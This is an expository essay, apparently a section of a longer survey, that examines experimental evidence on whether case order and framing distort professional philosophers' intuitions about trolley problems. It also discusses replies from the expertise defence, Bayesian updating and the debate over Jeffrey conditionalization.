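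The evidence that order affects ethicists more than other philosophers is weak. The interaction between order and specialisation was not significant (p = 0.06), and it was one of eleven such comparisons between groups of philosophers. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result that extreme would be 1 − 0.94¹¹, or about one half. With only about 50 ethicists in each order, the usual margin of error puts their true shift between about 12 and 48 points. The other philosophers' true shift is between about 0 and 20 points, so the two could be the same. Ethicists' shifts were larger in both experiments, which is a reason to test more of them.

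Specialists are unlikely to be immune to order, since even the low end of the range for their order effect is 12 points. Of the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied, 77% said they knew both trolley problems and the doctrine of the double effect, 40% said they had a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. A third knew of earlier research on philosophers' responses to trolley problems. None of these groups showed a detectably smaller order effect, and the trends were towards larger ones.

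However, the tests on these smaller groups were weak. They had 80% power only for odds ratios between 1.3 and 1.5, which means order effects that differ by a factor of about three to five. They could easily have missed a group of experts with no order effect at all, though the trends in the opposite direction make this less of a worry.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman still think that order effects in trolley cases must disappear at some level of expertise. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, for instance, to rate Push and Switch the same in one order and differently in the other. When they announced the results, one reader thought this view was optimistic because psychologists had found order effects in the scores of expert gymnastics judges.

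### A result that did not replicate

The 2015 experiment also asked about the doctrine of the double effect, and this time case order made no difference to philosophers' answers. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 59% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who read Push or Drop first, a tiny gap in the opposite direction from the one in 2012. Non-philosophers were somewhat more likely to endorse the doctrine if they had read Push or Drop first (58% against 51%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted the reverse and could not explain the result.

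The order effect among philosophers was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval excludes the 16-point effect found in 2012, at least under the new conditions. The interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one.

The conditions differed from those in the earlier research, though. Half of the participants had instructions to reflect, half read Drop instead of Push, and everyone worked through two unrelated problems before reaching the question about the doctrine. The questionnaire also left out the moral luck cases. Only 66 philosophers both took it in nearly its original form and did not know about the earlier research. Among them, 22 of 40 (55%) endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, and 14 of 26 (54%) did after reading Push first. With so few people,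 the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

The effect of order on verdicts about cases has therefore held up in a second sample, but its effect on philosophers' principles has not. This weakens the charge that philosophers choose principles to justify verdicts that order produced. There is still some evidence that the cases philosophers have just read influence their principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether helping several people by harming one in a personal, face-to-face way is better than, worse than or the same as doing so less personally. Among philosophers who had read Drop, 32% answered "better", compared with 22% of those who had read Push. This difference comes from which cases they read, not from the order of the cases.

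### Other influences on philosophers' verdicts

Researchers have tested philosophers for the effects of several apparently irrelevant influences, including order. The two unrelated problems in the 2015 experiment came from research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Some participants read that Programme A will save 200 people, and that Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that 600 people die under Programme A.

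When the first such problem they read used the word "die", 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32% when it used "saved". For non-philosophers, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' 47-point gap is more than twice the size of any order effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in philosophers as a whole on the trolley cases. One possible defence is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have the same effect on the second problem as on the first, but people's second answers moved towards those that the opposite wording produces.

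Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested the philosopher Peter Unger's claim that people who condemn Push would change their minds if the case included extra options irrelevant to whether pushing is right. The researchers gave the dilemma to lay people and expert moral philosophers, with and without the extra options. The extra options raised the ratings for pushing, and the experts were no less susceptible than the lay people. This matters because verdicts on Push hardly change with case order, which could make them seem stable.

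Philosophers' judgments may also differ from other people's without being more stable. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) asked philosophers and undergraduates whether a visitor must shoot one captive to stop a captain from killing twenty. Among philosophers, 36% said yes when the visitor was "you" and 9% when it was "Jim". Undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% saying yes for "you" and 53% for "Jim". But the study was small, with 62 philosophers and 40 undergraduates, and a later study casts doubt on the effect.

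In the broadest study so far, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and lay people on five biases in a preregistered experiment. They randomly assigned each person to a positive or a negative version of all five cases. In the Focus case, for example, Carl can draw a shark away from five swimmers by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how much they agreed that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed.

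Across all five cases combined, the wording significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference was not significant. The table gives the results for each bias, as the researchers reported them on Daily Nous. "Clear" means the effect was significant on a standard two-sided test. "Weak" means it was significant only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a shift in the predicted direction and so requires less evidence.

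| Bias | What differs between versions | Moral philosophers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the question mentions the people saved or the person killed | None found | Clear |
| Prospect | Whether a risky choice is about lives saved or lives lost | Clear | Clear |
| Accounting | How the description groups gains and losses | Weak | Weak |
| Perspective | Whether the agent is "you" or someone else | None found | None found |
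| Decoy | Whether there is an extra option that makes another look better | Weak | Weak |

Horvath and Wiegmann used the Perspective case to test the kind of effect that Tobia and colleagues had reported. They concluded that the effect is probably not real in either group, and they mention another failed replication. The other results are less favourable to philosophers. Philosophers showed one clear effect, Prospect, which is also the best known of the five, so familiarity did not prevent it.

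Philosophers seem to have had an advantage only in the Focus case. When Schwitzgebel asked how secure this result was, Wiegmann acknowledged that it would not be significant after a correction for testing several biases, but said he would bet on it replicating. Even if it replicates, Horvath and Wiegmann consider it "cold comfort" for the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted from the armchair that philosophers would resist this bias but succumb to Prospect. Defenders would have to establish philosophers' advantage one bias at a time.

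None of this adds to the evidence on case order, because Horvath and Wiegmann gave everyone the five cases in the same order, and the effect of irrelevant options is not an order effect. No replication of the order effect in professional philosophers appears to have been published between 2022 and 2026. Premises 1 and 5 therefore still depend largely on two experiments by the same two researchers. One of them, Schwitzgebel, has said that confident conclusions would require converging evidence from several laboratories.

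## Whether these experiments tested expertise

A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should already have an answer to Switch. The philosopher can repeat that answer on a questionnaire, so it shouldn't matter which case came before. Rini calls this the familiarity problem in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, and uses it to question whether the 2012 experiment tested expertise at all.

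### The familiarity problem

Rini's argument does not assume that philosophers are reliable. Order may have badly distorted a philosopher's verdict on Switch when they first met the case as a student. If they then settled on that verdict, they would still give it today, whichever case came first. Rini later gave Peter Singer as an example of someone with a settled view. Singer has argued for decades about whether people who would save a drowning child must also help the distant poor. If someone asked him that question at a conference, it would be very strange for him to need a moment to work out an answer.

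An order effect in philosophers should therefore surprise even people who think philosophers judge no better than anyone else. Rini compares this finding to a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish seemed to respond to pictures of social situations. If a method gives a result that we had independent reason not to expect, we should either explain the result or doubt the method. Rini thinks the order effect can be explained and considers four explanations.

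One objection is that some participants were not experts. People can misstate their qualifications online, and a few philosophers with doctorates may never have studied trolley cases. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had recruited philosophers mostly by asking department chairs to forward an email, and that most responses came within days of these requests.

Inattention could also explain the order effects, though Rini now agrees that neither this explanation nor the previous one is likely. A philosopher hurrying through a survey might react to a trolley case without recognising it, just as Rini once stepped around a woman blocking the aisle of a coffee shop and realised only afterwards that she was a friend. But the median response times in the 2012 study were 40 seconds for the first scenario and 34 for the second, which is enough for some thought about a short case. In the 2015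 study, instructions to reflect did not reduce the order effect.

Philosophers may also recognise the cases but have no settled answer to them. Rini cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which only 47.9% of philosophers simply accepted switching or not switching. The others gave answers that included "leaning toward" one option and saying that there is no fact of the matter. A questionnaire that forces these philosophers to choose may record only a weak inclination, which Rini argues has little to do with their work, where they take no position.

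This explanation has two weaknesses. Someone who leans towards switching has a view, even if it is tentative. And philosophers without settled views still influence the debate. Schwitzgebel expects that Frances Kamm, who has published extensively on trolley cases, would give stable verdicts. But most of Kamm's professional readers don't write about these cases, and their reactions help determine which arguments the field accepts. If those reactions are unstable, the order of the cases can affect which arguments are accepted even when it doesn't change the leading specialists' verdicts.

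The last explanation is that philosophers have already formed views about the cases, but those views have varied over time. They may not notice this because they can mistake their current reaction for the one they have always had. Schwitzgebel and Cushman favour this explanation, and it is the only one that Rini regards as a possible threat to expertise.

### Known and unknown instability

Rini thinks that the threat from changing answers depends on whether philosophers know that their answers change. John Rawls held that moral theory should start from considered judgments, which are confident, stable, attentive to the facts of the case, and made without consulting a theory. If a philosopher knows that they find Push clearly wrong on some days and not on others, and they base no conclusions on that intuition, its instability does no harm. Rini found several philosophers who readily said that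 trolley cases leave them conflicted, and who weren't surprised that order affects people's answers.

Some evidence suggests that people can detect this kind of instability in themselves. In a 2010 experiment on people without philosophical training, Jennifer Cole Wright found that order was less likely to affect judgments they held with high confidence. Rini concludes that the experiments threaten expertise only if philosophers' intuitions change over time without their knowing it, and these same philosophers believe they are experts on the question.

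This is a reasonable standard, but if philosophers stay reliable by setting aside unstable verdicts on Switch and Push, they can no longer use those verdicts to support the doctrine of the double effect.

### Buckwalter's reply and the 2015 evidence

Buckwalter, in *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, objects that the familiarity problem rests on three empirical claims for which Rini gives no evidence. They are that philosophers already knew the cases, that they answer familiar cases from memory, and that memory is immune to order effects. (Buckwalter had worked with Tobia and Stich on the other study that Rini criticised.)

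Buckwalter doubts that philosophers had worked out opinions about all seventeen scenarios in the 2012 questionnaire. In one, a construction worker breaks the rules by throwing bags of concrete off a roof, and one bag kills a passer-by. In another, a firefighter can save five children only by smashing a window, which will knock a toddler's crib off a platform outside. Nobody answering the questionnaire could have remembered an earlier verdict on either case.

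Rini had anticipated part of this reply. A trained philosopher would probably notice that Mike's dilemma has the structure of Switch, since the toddler's death is a side effect of the rescue, and could apply a settled view of such cases. But memory alone isn't enough to do this, because the philosopher also has to decide that the new details make no moral difference, and the previous case could influence that decision.

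Buckwalter's third point is that people who rely on memory may pay less attention to the details in front of them and so make more mistakes, though Buckwalter presents this only as a possibility that nobody has tested. Rini answered that it is common sense that experts recall their answers to familiar questions, and that anyone who denies it has the burden of proof. Buckwalter is right that this is still a psychological claim about experts. But Buckwalter overstates Rini's conclusion by treating it as a call to discard the findings. Rini is willing to accept that order changed philosophers' answers, and disputes whether this counts against their expertise.

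The 2015 experiment is a better test of Rini's objection, because it used standard boxcar cases that most of the philosophers said they knew. Those who reported familiarity, expertise or a stable opinion did not show smaller order effects than the rest. The experiment on irrelevant options also counts against the objection, because a philosopher with a settled verdict on pushing could have given it with or without the extra options. Horvath (2022) reports in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* that the ethicists in that experiment were also no less susceptible to order effects than lay people, so it is a third experiment that supports premise 5.

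Rini replied to the 2015 results by questioning what the participants meant by "stable". In Rini's argument, an intuition is stable if a person responds to the same case in the same way over time. But few professionals want to call their opinions unstable, and the questionnaire did not explain that unstable opinions are harmless if nobody relies on them. So some philosophers may have claimed more stability than they would in a discussion of the expertise defence.

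This reluctance seems to have been limited. Schwitzgebel and Cushman put the question only to participants who knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine. Nearly half of the philosophers in this group did not claim a stable opinion.

A more serious problem is that someone can have a stable opinion about the trolley problem without having a stable score for it. They may have believed for twenty years that throwing the switch is permissible without ever considering how good it is on a scale from 1 to 7. Their score could move from 3 to 4 without any change in that belief. Such shifts can't easily explain the whole order effect, though, because the order also changed how often people gave the two cases the same score. Someone who firmly believes that pushing is worse should score it as worse in either order.

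### Whom to test

Rini wants researchers to test philosophers who use particular intuitions in their work and believe that those intuitions are stable and reliable. If order affects these people, Rini agrees that the expertise defence is in serious trouble. Using unfamiliar cases would not be enough, because a case has to share the logical structure of the standard ones to be relevant, and philosophers would recognise the structure. (Language models raise a similar difficulty, since trolley cases are common in the text they learn from.)

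Rini instead recommends asking the same philosophers at two different times. The questionnaire should include answers such as "not sure" and "no settled view", and questions about how confident they are and whether they think their training protects them from distortion.

Comparing separate groups of such experts would require many more people than either experiment had. Researchers would need about 200 experts in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 14 percentage points, about the size of philosophers' shift in 2015. Only 20% of the philosophers in 2015 claimed expertise on these cases, so at that rate researchers would have to recruit about 2,000 philosophers to get 400 experts.

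In July, Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting philosophers for a five-minute study of their intuitions about thought experiments. Participants would see how philosophers and non-philosophers had answered.

### From the group to the individual

Rini also points out that the experiments did not find distortion in most philosophers. In 2012, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the cases in one order and 28% did after reading them in the other, from which Rini infers that order affected only 42% of them. But the difference between the two groups is only the minimum share of philosophers whose answer depends on the order, and the true share could be as high as 98%.

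For the 2015 verdicts, the range is 14% to 92%. The highest figures are far-fetched, because they require many philosophers to react to the same order in opposite ways. Still, the data leave open whether most philosophers are stable, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman acknowledged.

The percentages also don't answer Demaree-Cotton's question of whether order always sways the same few people or occasionally sways everyone. Most philosophers have stable verdicts if it always sways the same few, but none do if it occasionally sways everyone.

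Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by questioning the same people repeatedly. In a 2019 study described by Horvath, Guido Löhr asked the same people about several versions of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of pleasant but artificial experiences. Philosophers were somewhat more consistent than lay people, but 29% of them still gave inconsistent answers. The study identified which individuals were inconsistent, though it did not measure order effects.

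If a stable subgroup exists, its members would need a way to know they belong to it. Rini concedes in a footnote that philosophers cannot find this out by introspection, and that responsible philosophers would apparently have to get tested. This seems to conflict with Rini's use of Wright's finding, which suggests that people can detect instability by noticing how confident they are.

The two claims are compatible if confidence is a useful but imperfect guide. Suppose that 20% of philosophers have unstable verdicts, and that 25% of this group say their verdicts are stable, compared with 50% of other philosophers. Listening only to philosophers who claim stability would then reduce the share with unstable verdicts from 20% to about 11%. But in the 2015 data, philosophers showed no sign of even this much self-knowledge, since those who claimed stable opinions tended to show larger order effects.

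Philosophers whose verdicts don't change with the order of the cases would not be trustworthy on that basis alone, because they can still disagree with each other. Identifying them would remove the doubt that order effects raise about their verdicts, but we would still not know which of them to believe.

### Skill in using cases

Rini, like Cushman and Greene, allows that philosophers may use their intuitions better without having better ones. The main evidence against this was the 2012 finding about philosophers' principles, which did not replicate in 2015. The order experiments are therefore much weaker evidence about how well philosophers use their intuitions than about the intuitions themselves.

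Egler and Ross divide skill in using intuitions into narrower skills, starting with three uses of thought experiments. In a standard use, a philosopher treats the verdict on a case as evidence for or against a theory. In an aporetic use, the philosopher brings out conflicting verdicts on a single case, such as a ship whose parts are all replaced during a voyage, to show that a concept needs refining. In a critical use, the philosopher asks which features of a case produce the verdict and whether those features should matter. Critics have mostly tested skill in the standard use. Someone could be poor at that and still be good at the critical use, which might even expose the distortion in their verdicts.

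The Drop case shows how philosophers could use intuitions critically in the trolley debate. A philosopher who knows that people judge Drop less harshly than Push has a reason to treat the verdict on Push as weaker evidence for the doctrine of the double effect, even if pushing still feels just as wrong.

The skills also differ by subject. Egler and Ross cite evidence that emotional reactions shape verdicts on trolley cases, and a prominent explanation of the order effect is that the reaction to Push carries over to Switch. A trolley specialist therefore needs to guard against emotional influences, while someone who studies knowledge needs to guard against judging other people as if they had the same information as the person judging them. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* similarly rejects the idea that philosophers have one set of reasoning skills that works in every domain.

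Egler and Ross's example of a successful skill comes from the philosophy of perception. A. J. Ayer defended an argument that begins from illusions, such as a straight stick that looks bent in water. J. L. Austin criticised it by examining how people ordinarily use the relevant words. Egler and Ross argue that experimental evidence supports using this method to guard against a specific bias in that debate. The nearest equivalent for trolley cases is the instruction in the 2015 study to consider other versions and descriptions of the case, which did not reduce the order effect. The argument for narrow expertise is therefore stronger in the philosophy of perception than in the cases at issue here.

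A more radical reply is that philosophers don't rely on quick verdicts. Horvath defends the view of Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen that philosophers usually give arguments for their verdicts on cases. Thomson's argument about the extra bit of track in Loop is an example. If philosophers' real evidence is the argument, an experiment that collects only ratings doesn't test their use of that evidence.

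But this reply fits the trolley debate less well than some other debates. Horvath names Kamm as a philosopher who openly relies on intuitions about cases, and Thomson's argument itself has a premise that readers must find plausible. Order might also affect judgments about such premises.

### Immune experts and informed experts

Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022) distinguish two kinds of expert. Immune experts are less susceptible than other people to distorting influences. Informed experts may be just as susceptible, but their judgments are still preferable because they understand the cases better. A reader of Push may not believe that one man's body could stop a boxcar, and may condemn pushing because it would probably fail. An informed expert accepts that it would work and answers the intended question. This is an advantage even if the order of the cases affects both readers equally.

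Schindler and Saint-Germier tested the idea on 484 philosophers and non-philosophers, using six thought experiments from theoretical philosophy. According to Horvath, the two groups' verdicts differed significantly in three of the six. The groups also differed significantly in three skills of interpretation, including judging whether a case is possible and which of its features are relevant. Schindler and Saint-Germier took their results to support the claim that philosophers are informed experts.

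Horvath is less impressed, because the two groups' answers were similar overall. In five of the six cases, the average philosopher and the average lay person were on the same side of the scale. Horvath contrasts this with chess, where a typical international master would lose to an average club player in only about 0.6% of games. He adds that chess players, unlike philosophers, get prompt and reliable feedback on thousands of positions, and that philosophy students don't defer to eminent philosophers' verdicts on cases the way amateurs defer to grandmasters.

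This is a good argument against comparing philosophers to chess masters, but even a small advantage would make informed experts' verdicts preferable. More importantly, the experiment included no moral cases. Better interpretation should help people answer the intended question in ethics too, but it may not help them decide whether saving five lives justifies pushing one man to his death.

Chess also helps show what is wrong with premise 4, that superior judges should vary less than other people. Horvath cites a study in which order affected how chess masters solved problems, even though they were far better than ordinary players. Grandmasters in the same study were not affected, so resistance to order effects may come with the highest levels of skill. But a judge can be much better than most people without reaching that level.

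The reply from informed expertise therefore blocks the second of the critics' three conclusions, that philosophers have no advantage over other people, because philosophers could still understand the cases better even if order affects everyone's verdicts equally. The reply does not challenge the first conclusion, that philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, since it is compatible with order distorting informed experts' verdicts as much as anyone's. The critics can no longer derive the third conclusion, that nobody should defer to philosophers about right and wrong, from order effects alone. Defenders would still have to show that better understanding makes philosophers' moral verdicts more accurate.

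## Learning from an earlier case or being biased by it

Someone who approves of throwing the switch may approve of it less after reading about a man pushed to his death. Their horror at Push may have biased their view of Switch, or they may have noticed that throwing the switch kills somebody too. Philosophers put cases side by side hoping that one will change how readers see another, so a changed verdict isn't always a bad sign. If Push can teach people something about Switch, case order changes the evidence they have when they answer. Premise 2 of the critics' argument, that case order has no bearing on what is right, could then be true even if nobody made a mistake.

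### Updating effects and genuine ordering effects

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, base a reply to the critics on the possibility that people learn from an earlier case. They divide order effects by when researchers measure them. Researchers measure an updating effect partway through a series, when people given different orders have seen different material. A genuine ordering effect remains after everyone has seen all the material.

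Suppose two groups read Switch and Push in opposite orders and score each case as they come to it. The group that starts with Switch scores it knowing only that case, while the other group scores it knowing both. Any difference between these scores is an updating effect. To find a genuine ordering effect, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question only after they had read both cases.

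Horne and Livengood claim that knowing only that a judgment shows an updating effect gives us no reason to distrust it. They do not assume that updating effects come from reliable thinking.

Horne and Livengood therefore see a dilemma for the critics, whose argument needs a principle that order effects make judgments unreliable (roughly, untrustworthy). If the principle covers updating effects, there is plenty of evidence that moral judgments show them, but the principle is false because it would count anyone who learns from one thing before judging the next as unreliable. If it covers only genuine ordering effects, there is little evidence that moral judgments show them. The principle would then also rule out deliberation, testimony, memory and perception, which are sensitive to order in the same way, and leave us very little to rely on. Horne and Livengood cite studies of order effects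 in judgments of duration, product taste tests, jurors' verdicts and people's recall of US presidents.

Schwitzgebel agrees that it would be silly to reject every way of learning that is subject to some order effect. He replies that it depends on how large and how common the effects are. In the moral cases he and Cushman had tried, opinion typically shifted by 10 to 20 percentage points, which he considers substantial.

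This is a good answer to the worry about perception. Premise 3 is only that a judgment is unreliable to the extent that it varies with something irrelevant, and we can accept this about eyesight and still rely on our eyes. But a critic who gives this answer can't infer from the existence of an order effect alone that philosophers' intuitions are untrustworthy. The critic has to argue from the size of the effect, which makes Demaree-Cotton's estimates relevant. The critic also has to assume that the shifts are errors, which they aren't if people are learning from the earlier case.

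### What an ideal learner would do

Probability theory shows what order effects an ideal learner would have. A Bayesian learner starts with odds on a claim and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose you think a new restaurant is as likely to be good as bad, so your odds that it is good are 1:1. A friend recommends it, which is three times as probable if the restaurant is good as if it is bad (a ratio of 3). You also see an empty dining room on a Saturday night, which is half as probable if the restaurant is good as if it is bad (a ratio of 1/2).

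| | Friend first | Empty room first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1:1 (50%) | 1:1 (50%) |
| After one piece of evidence | 3:1 (75%) | 1:2 (33%) |
| After both | 3:2 (60%) | 3:2 (60%) |

Halfway through, your opinion depends heavily on the order, but at the end it doesn't, because multiplying by 3 and then by 1/2 is the same as multiplying by 1/2 and then by 3. An ideal learner therefore shows an updating effect and no genuine ordering effect. This doesn't require the two pieces of evidence to be independent. For a claim H and evidence A and B,

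P(A | H)/P(A | not-H) × P(B | A, H)/P(B | A, not-H) = P(A and B | H)/P(A and B | not-H),

and the right-hand side is the same whichever piece of evidence came first.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, give an intuitive reason why the order in which you read two newspaper columns shouldn't affect your final opinions: you have the same total information either way. They call this requirement commutativity. Some natural ways of forming opinions violate it. If you are 40% confident in a claim and average your confidence with that of a columnist at 80%, you move to 60%, and averaging again with a columnist at 20% brings you to 40%. In the reverse order, you move to 30% and then to 55%. The results differ because averaging in this way gives the last columnist twice the weight of the one before.

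The trolley experiments compare people who have read only Switch with people who have read Push and then Switch. In the restaurant example, we would similarly compare people who have heard only the friend's recommendation with people who saw the empty room and then heard the recommendation. Ideal learners in these two groups would say 75% and 60%, respectively, so a gap of 15 points can appear without anyone reasoning badly.

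However, Push is an imaginary case, so it gives no new information about the world, as an empty dining room does about a restaurant. Someone who had already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs would learn nothing from it. Real people haven't done this, so an imaginary case can draw their attention to a consideration they had overlooked or to an unwelcome consequence of a principle they accept. But they should have less left to learn if they have already thought a lot about such cases.

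An ideal learner also can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. If you know that thinking about Push will make you think worse of throwing the switch, and you regard the change as an improvement, you should think worse of it already. Philosophers who specialise in these cases already know Push, so a predictable drop in their scores for Switch is hard to explain as ideal learning.

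### When the order of updates changes the result

The restaurant example assumes that you are certain of your evidence. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for situations where you aren't, such as a glimpse in poor light. If a glimpse changes the probability of e, then Jeffrey conditionalization gives the new probability of another claim p as

new P(p) = old P(p | e) × new P(e) + old P(p | not-e) × new P(not-e).

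Suppose a witness sees a car at dusk and at first thinks there is a 50% chance that it is green. The witness also thinks there is a 90% chance that the car is Anna's if it is green, and a 10% chance if it isn't. One look raises the probability of green to 80%, and a second look lowers it to 30%. The probability that the car is Anna's is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%. If the probability of green instead moves to 30% and then to 80%, the probability that the car is Anna's ends at 74%. The order of the updates changes the final opinion, which looks like a genuine ordering effect in someone who follows the rule correctly.

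Lange (2000) replied in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* that reversing the updates does not reverse the experiences behind them. In the car example, the witness needs a look that favours green by 4 to 1 to move from 50% to 80%, and then one that counts against green by more than 9 to 1 to move down to 30%. The reversed updates require different looks. Moving from 50% to 30% takes one that counts against green by only 7 to 3, and moving from 30% to 80% takes one that favours green by more than 9 to 1. If the witness had the original two looks in reverse order, the probability of green would go from 50% to about 10% and then to 30%, where it ended before.

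Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, thinks this does not rescue Jeffrey's rule. Either the rule is defective because the order of its inputs matters, or it has the wrong kind of inputs. In the car example, the input "30% green" depends on both what the witness has just seen and what the witness believed beforehand, so it isn't a pure record of the evidence.

Horne and Livengood raise a further difficulty with the example of a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl. The child may have two pieces of evidence, a laugh and a scowl, or just one, a laugh that turns into a scowl. If she has one, the order is part of the evidence, and a child who sees a scowl turn into a laugh has learned something different. Schwitzgebel finds such cases interesting but doubts that trolley problems put to specialists are like them. His doubt seems justified, because the order of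 two cases on a questionnaire is randomly assigned and so is not evidence about either case, whereas the order of the mother's expressions is evidence about her mood.

Using Lange's reply to defend philosophers moves the fault from their updating to their reactions. Many philosophers treat their reaction to a case as evidence, and someone who has just read Push reacts differently to Switch than someone who hasn't. Perhaps the two have had different experiences and may reasonably reach different conclusions. But if the witness's first look makes them expect green, and this makes the car look green the second time, the witness counts the first look twice. A philosopher makes the same mistake if horror at Push affects their reaction to Switch and they then treat the two reactions as separate evidence.

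### What the experiments on philosophers measured

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants scored each case after reading it, so the order effects on their scores are updating effects. So are the order effects on equivalence ratings, because each compares a score given after reading one case with a score given after reading both. A reader might decide after reading Push that throwing the switch is just as bad as pushing. If they see Switch first, they might give it a 3 and then give Push a 5. If they see Push first, they give both cases a 5. They end with the same opinion in either order, but they rate the cases equally only when Push comes first.

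Participants answered the question about the doctrine of the double effect at the end, when they had all read the same cases. Horne and Livengood accept that this question measured a genuine ordering effect. That effect appeared in 2012 but did not recur in 2015. By the stricter standard, then, the evidence against philosophers is one positive result and one negative result. The negative result comes from the larger sample, though under different conditions.

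In the 2015 results, the order of the cases affected the scores but not the final views on the doctrine. We would expect this pattern from ideal learners, but also from philosophers who had made up their minds about the doctrine long ago and whose reaction to Push briefly affected how they scored the next case.

Schwitzgebel objects that the labels are loaded. If we know that nobody is learning, a difference that researchers measure partway through is still an order effect. He accepts that most studies of novices don't rule out learning. But he and Cushman tested experts, few of whom could have learned enough from a short questionnaire to justify changing their minds about whether Push and Switch are equivalent.

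The 2015 results support this reply. Philosophers who already knew the cases should have had the least to learn, but their order effects were no smaller than those of other philosophers. Someone could answer that Push reminded them of a consideration they already knew, and that a reminder can improve a verdict. But then the philosophers who read Switch first overlooked a consideration that they had known about for years and that would have changed their answer, which is a weakness in an expert even if it isn't bias.

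A direct test would be to have everyone score both cases again after reading both. If the two groups then agreed, their earlier difference would have been only an updating effect. The test wouldn't be perfect, since people might repeat their first scores to look consistent.

### Why Switch falls and Push stays put

The order effect in trolley cases is mostly one-way: judgments of Switch shift when it follows certain other cases, but judgments of those cases change little when they follow Switch. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, noticed this pattern in earlier experiments, including some by researchers who were not looking for order effects. In a 1996 study by Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill, Switch scored an average of 2.9 on a scale from −5 to 5 when it came first, and 1.5 when it followed two cases about killing a healthy person to save five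 patients. The scores for the other two cases barely changed. In a 2008 study by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94% of participants accepted throwing the switch when Switch came first and 78% when Push did, but about the same share accepted pushing in both orders (48% and 46%).

Wiegmann and colleagues then tried to make the effect as large as possible. They gave 50 people in Göttingen a series of five cases that changed gradually from Push to Switch, or the same series in reverse. Participants scored each proposed action from 1 to 6 and could not change earlier answers. Switch averaged 4.08 when it came first, with 68% of people approving of it, and 2.68 when it came last, with 32% approving. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders.

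Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 still rejected the action when they reached Switch, so the gradual changes between cases gave them few points at which to start approving. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 disapproved by the time they reached Push.

Wiegmann and colleagues offered two possible explanations, which their experiment could not distinguish. One is that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Parents who forbid a child to play with knives will have a reason ready, but they don't explain why the child may breathe. Someone who condemns Push may therefore think of a principle, such as "You must not kill an innocent person", and apply it to the later cases, including Switch. Someone who first approves of Switch has no principle in mind to apply to Push.

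If this explanation is right, the shift involves some learning. People who state a principle and apply it to the next case are doing what teachers of ethics ask of them. But the principle is crude, and people adopt it only because Push came first. Those who start with Switch also end up condemning Push, so they should find the same principle and reconsider Switch. If they don't, their final view of Switch still depends on the order, which would be a genuine order effect.

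The other explanation is that Push provokes a strong emotional reaction that carries over to Switch, while the calmer reaction to Switch is too weak to affect Push. This is distortion on almost any view, because the feeling is about a different case. Wiegmann and colleagues mention one possible exception. If moral judgments consist partly of emotions, as some philosophers think, an order that changes people's emotions might be morally relevant. They doubt that any philosopher would argue this, and anyone who did would still have to explain why a feeling about the man on the bridge should count against throwing the switch.

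Wiegmann and colleagues treat order as irrelevant and conclude that people's intuitions were seriously flawed in four of the five cases. That conclusion is premature if Horne and Livengood are right, since the two groups had read different things by the time they judged Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues acknowledge that making people judge each case before seeing the next was artificial. Philosophers often discuss long series of similar cases, but they can read several before judging any.

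### Killing and saving on separate paths

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, developed a third explanation, the causal model theory. In Switch, throwing the switch has two separate effects, saving the people on the main track and killing the person on the side track, and a reader can concentrate on either. In Push, the rescue depends on the man's death, so a reader can think about the killing alone but can't trace how the push leads to the rescue without also thinking about the killing.

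Most people who read Switch on its own seem to concentrate on the rescue. Readers who start with Push have been concentrating on the killing, so when they find a matching path in Switch, they concentrate on that instead. Readers who start with Switch come to Push thinking about rescue, but they find no path to the rescue that avoids the death, and they condemn pushing as usual. Wiegmann and Waldmann compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing. Most people see four prongs in it, but they see three if they have just looked at an unambiguous drawing.

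Their theory requires a matching path in the second case and a large enough difference between people's usual verdicts on the two cases. To test it, they invented a case called PosPush, in which a train is heading towards three people. A bystander can push them to safety, but the train will then kill one person further along the track. Although PosPush involves pushing, the push saves people directly, and most participants approved of it. The table gives average scores from three experiments, on a scale from 1 (certainly should not) to 6 (certainly should).

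| Case | Other case | Score when first | Score when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
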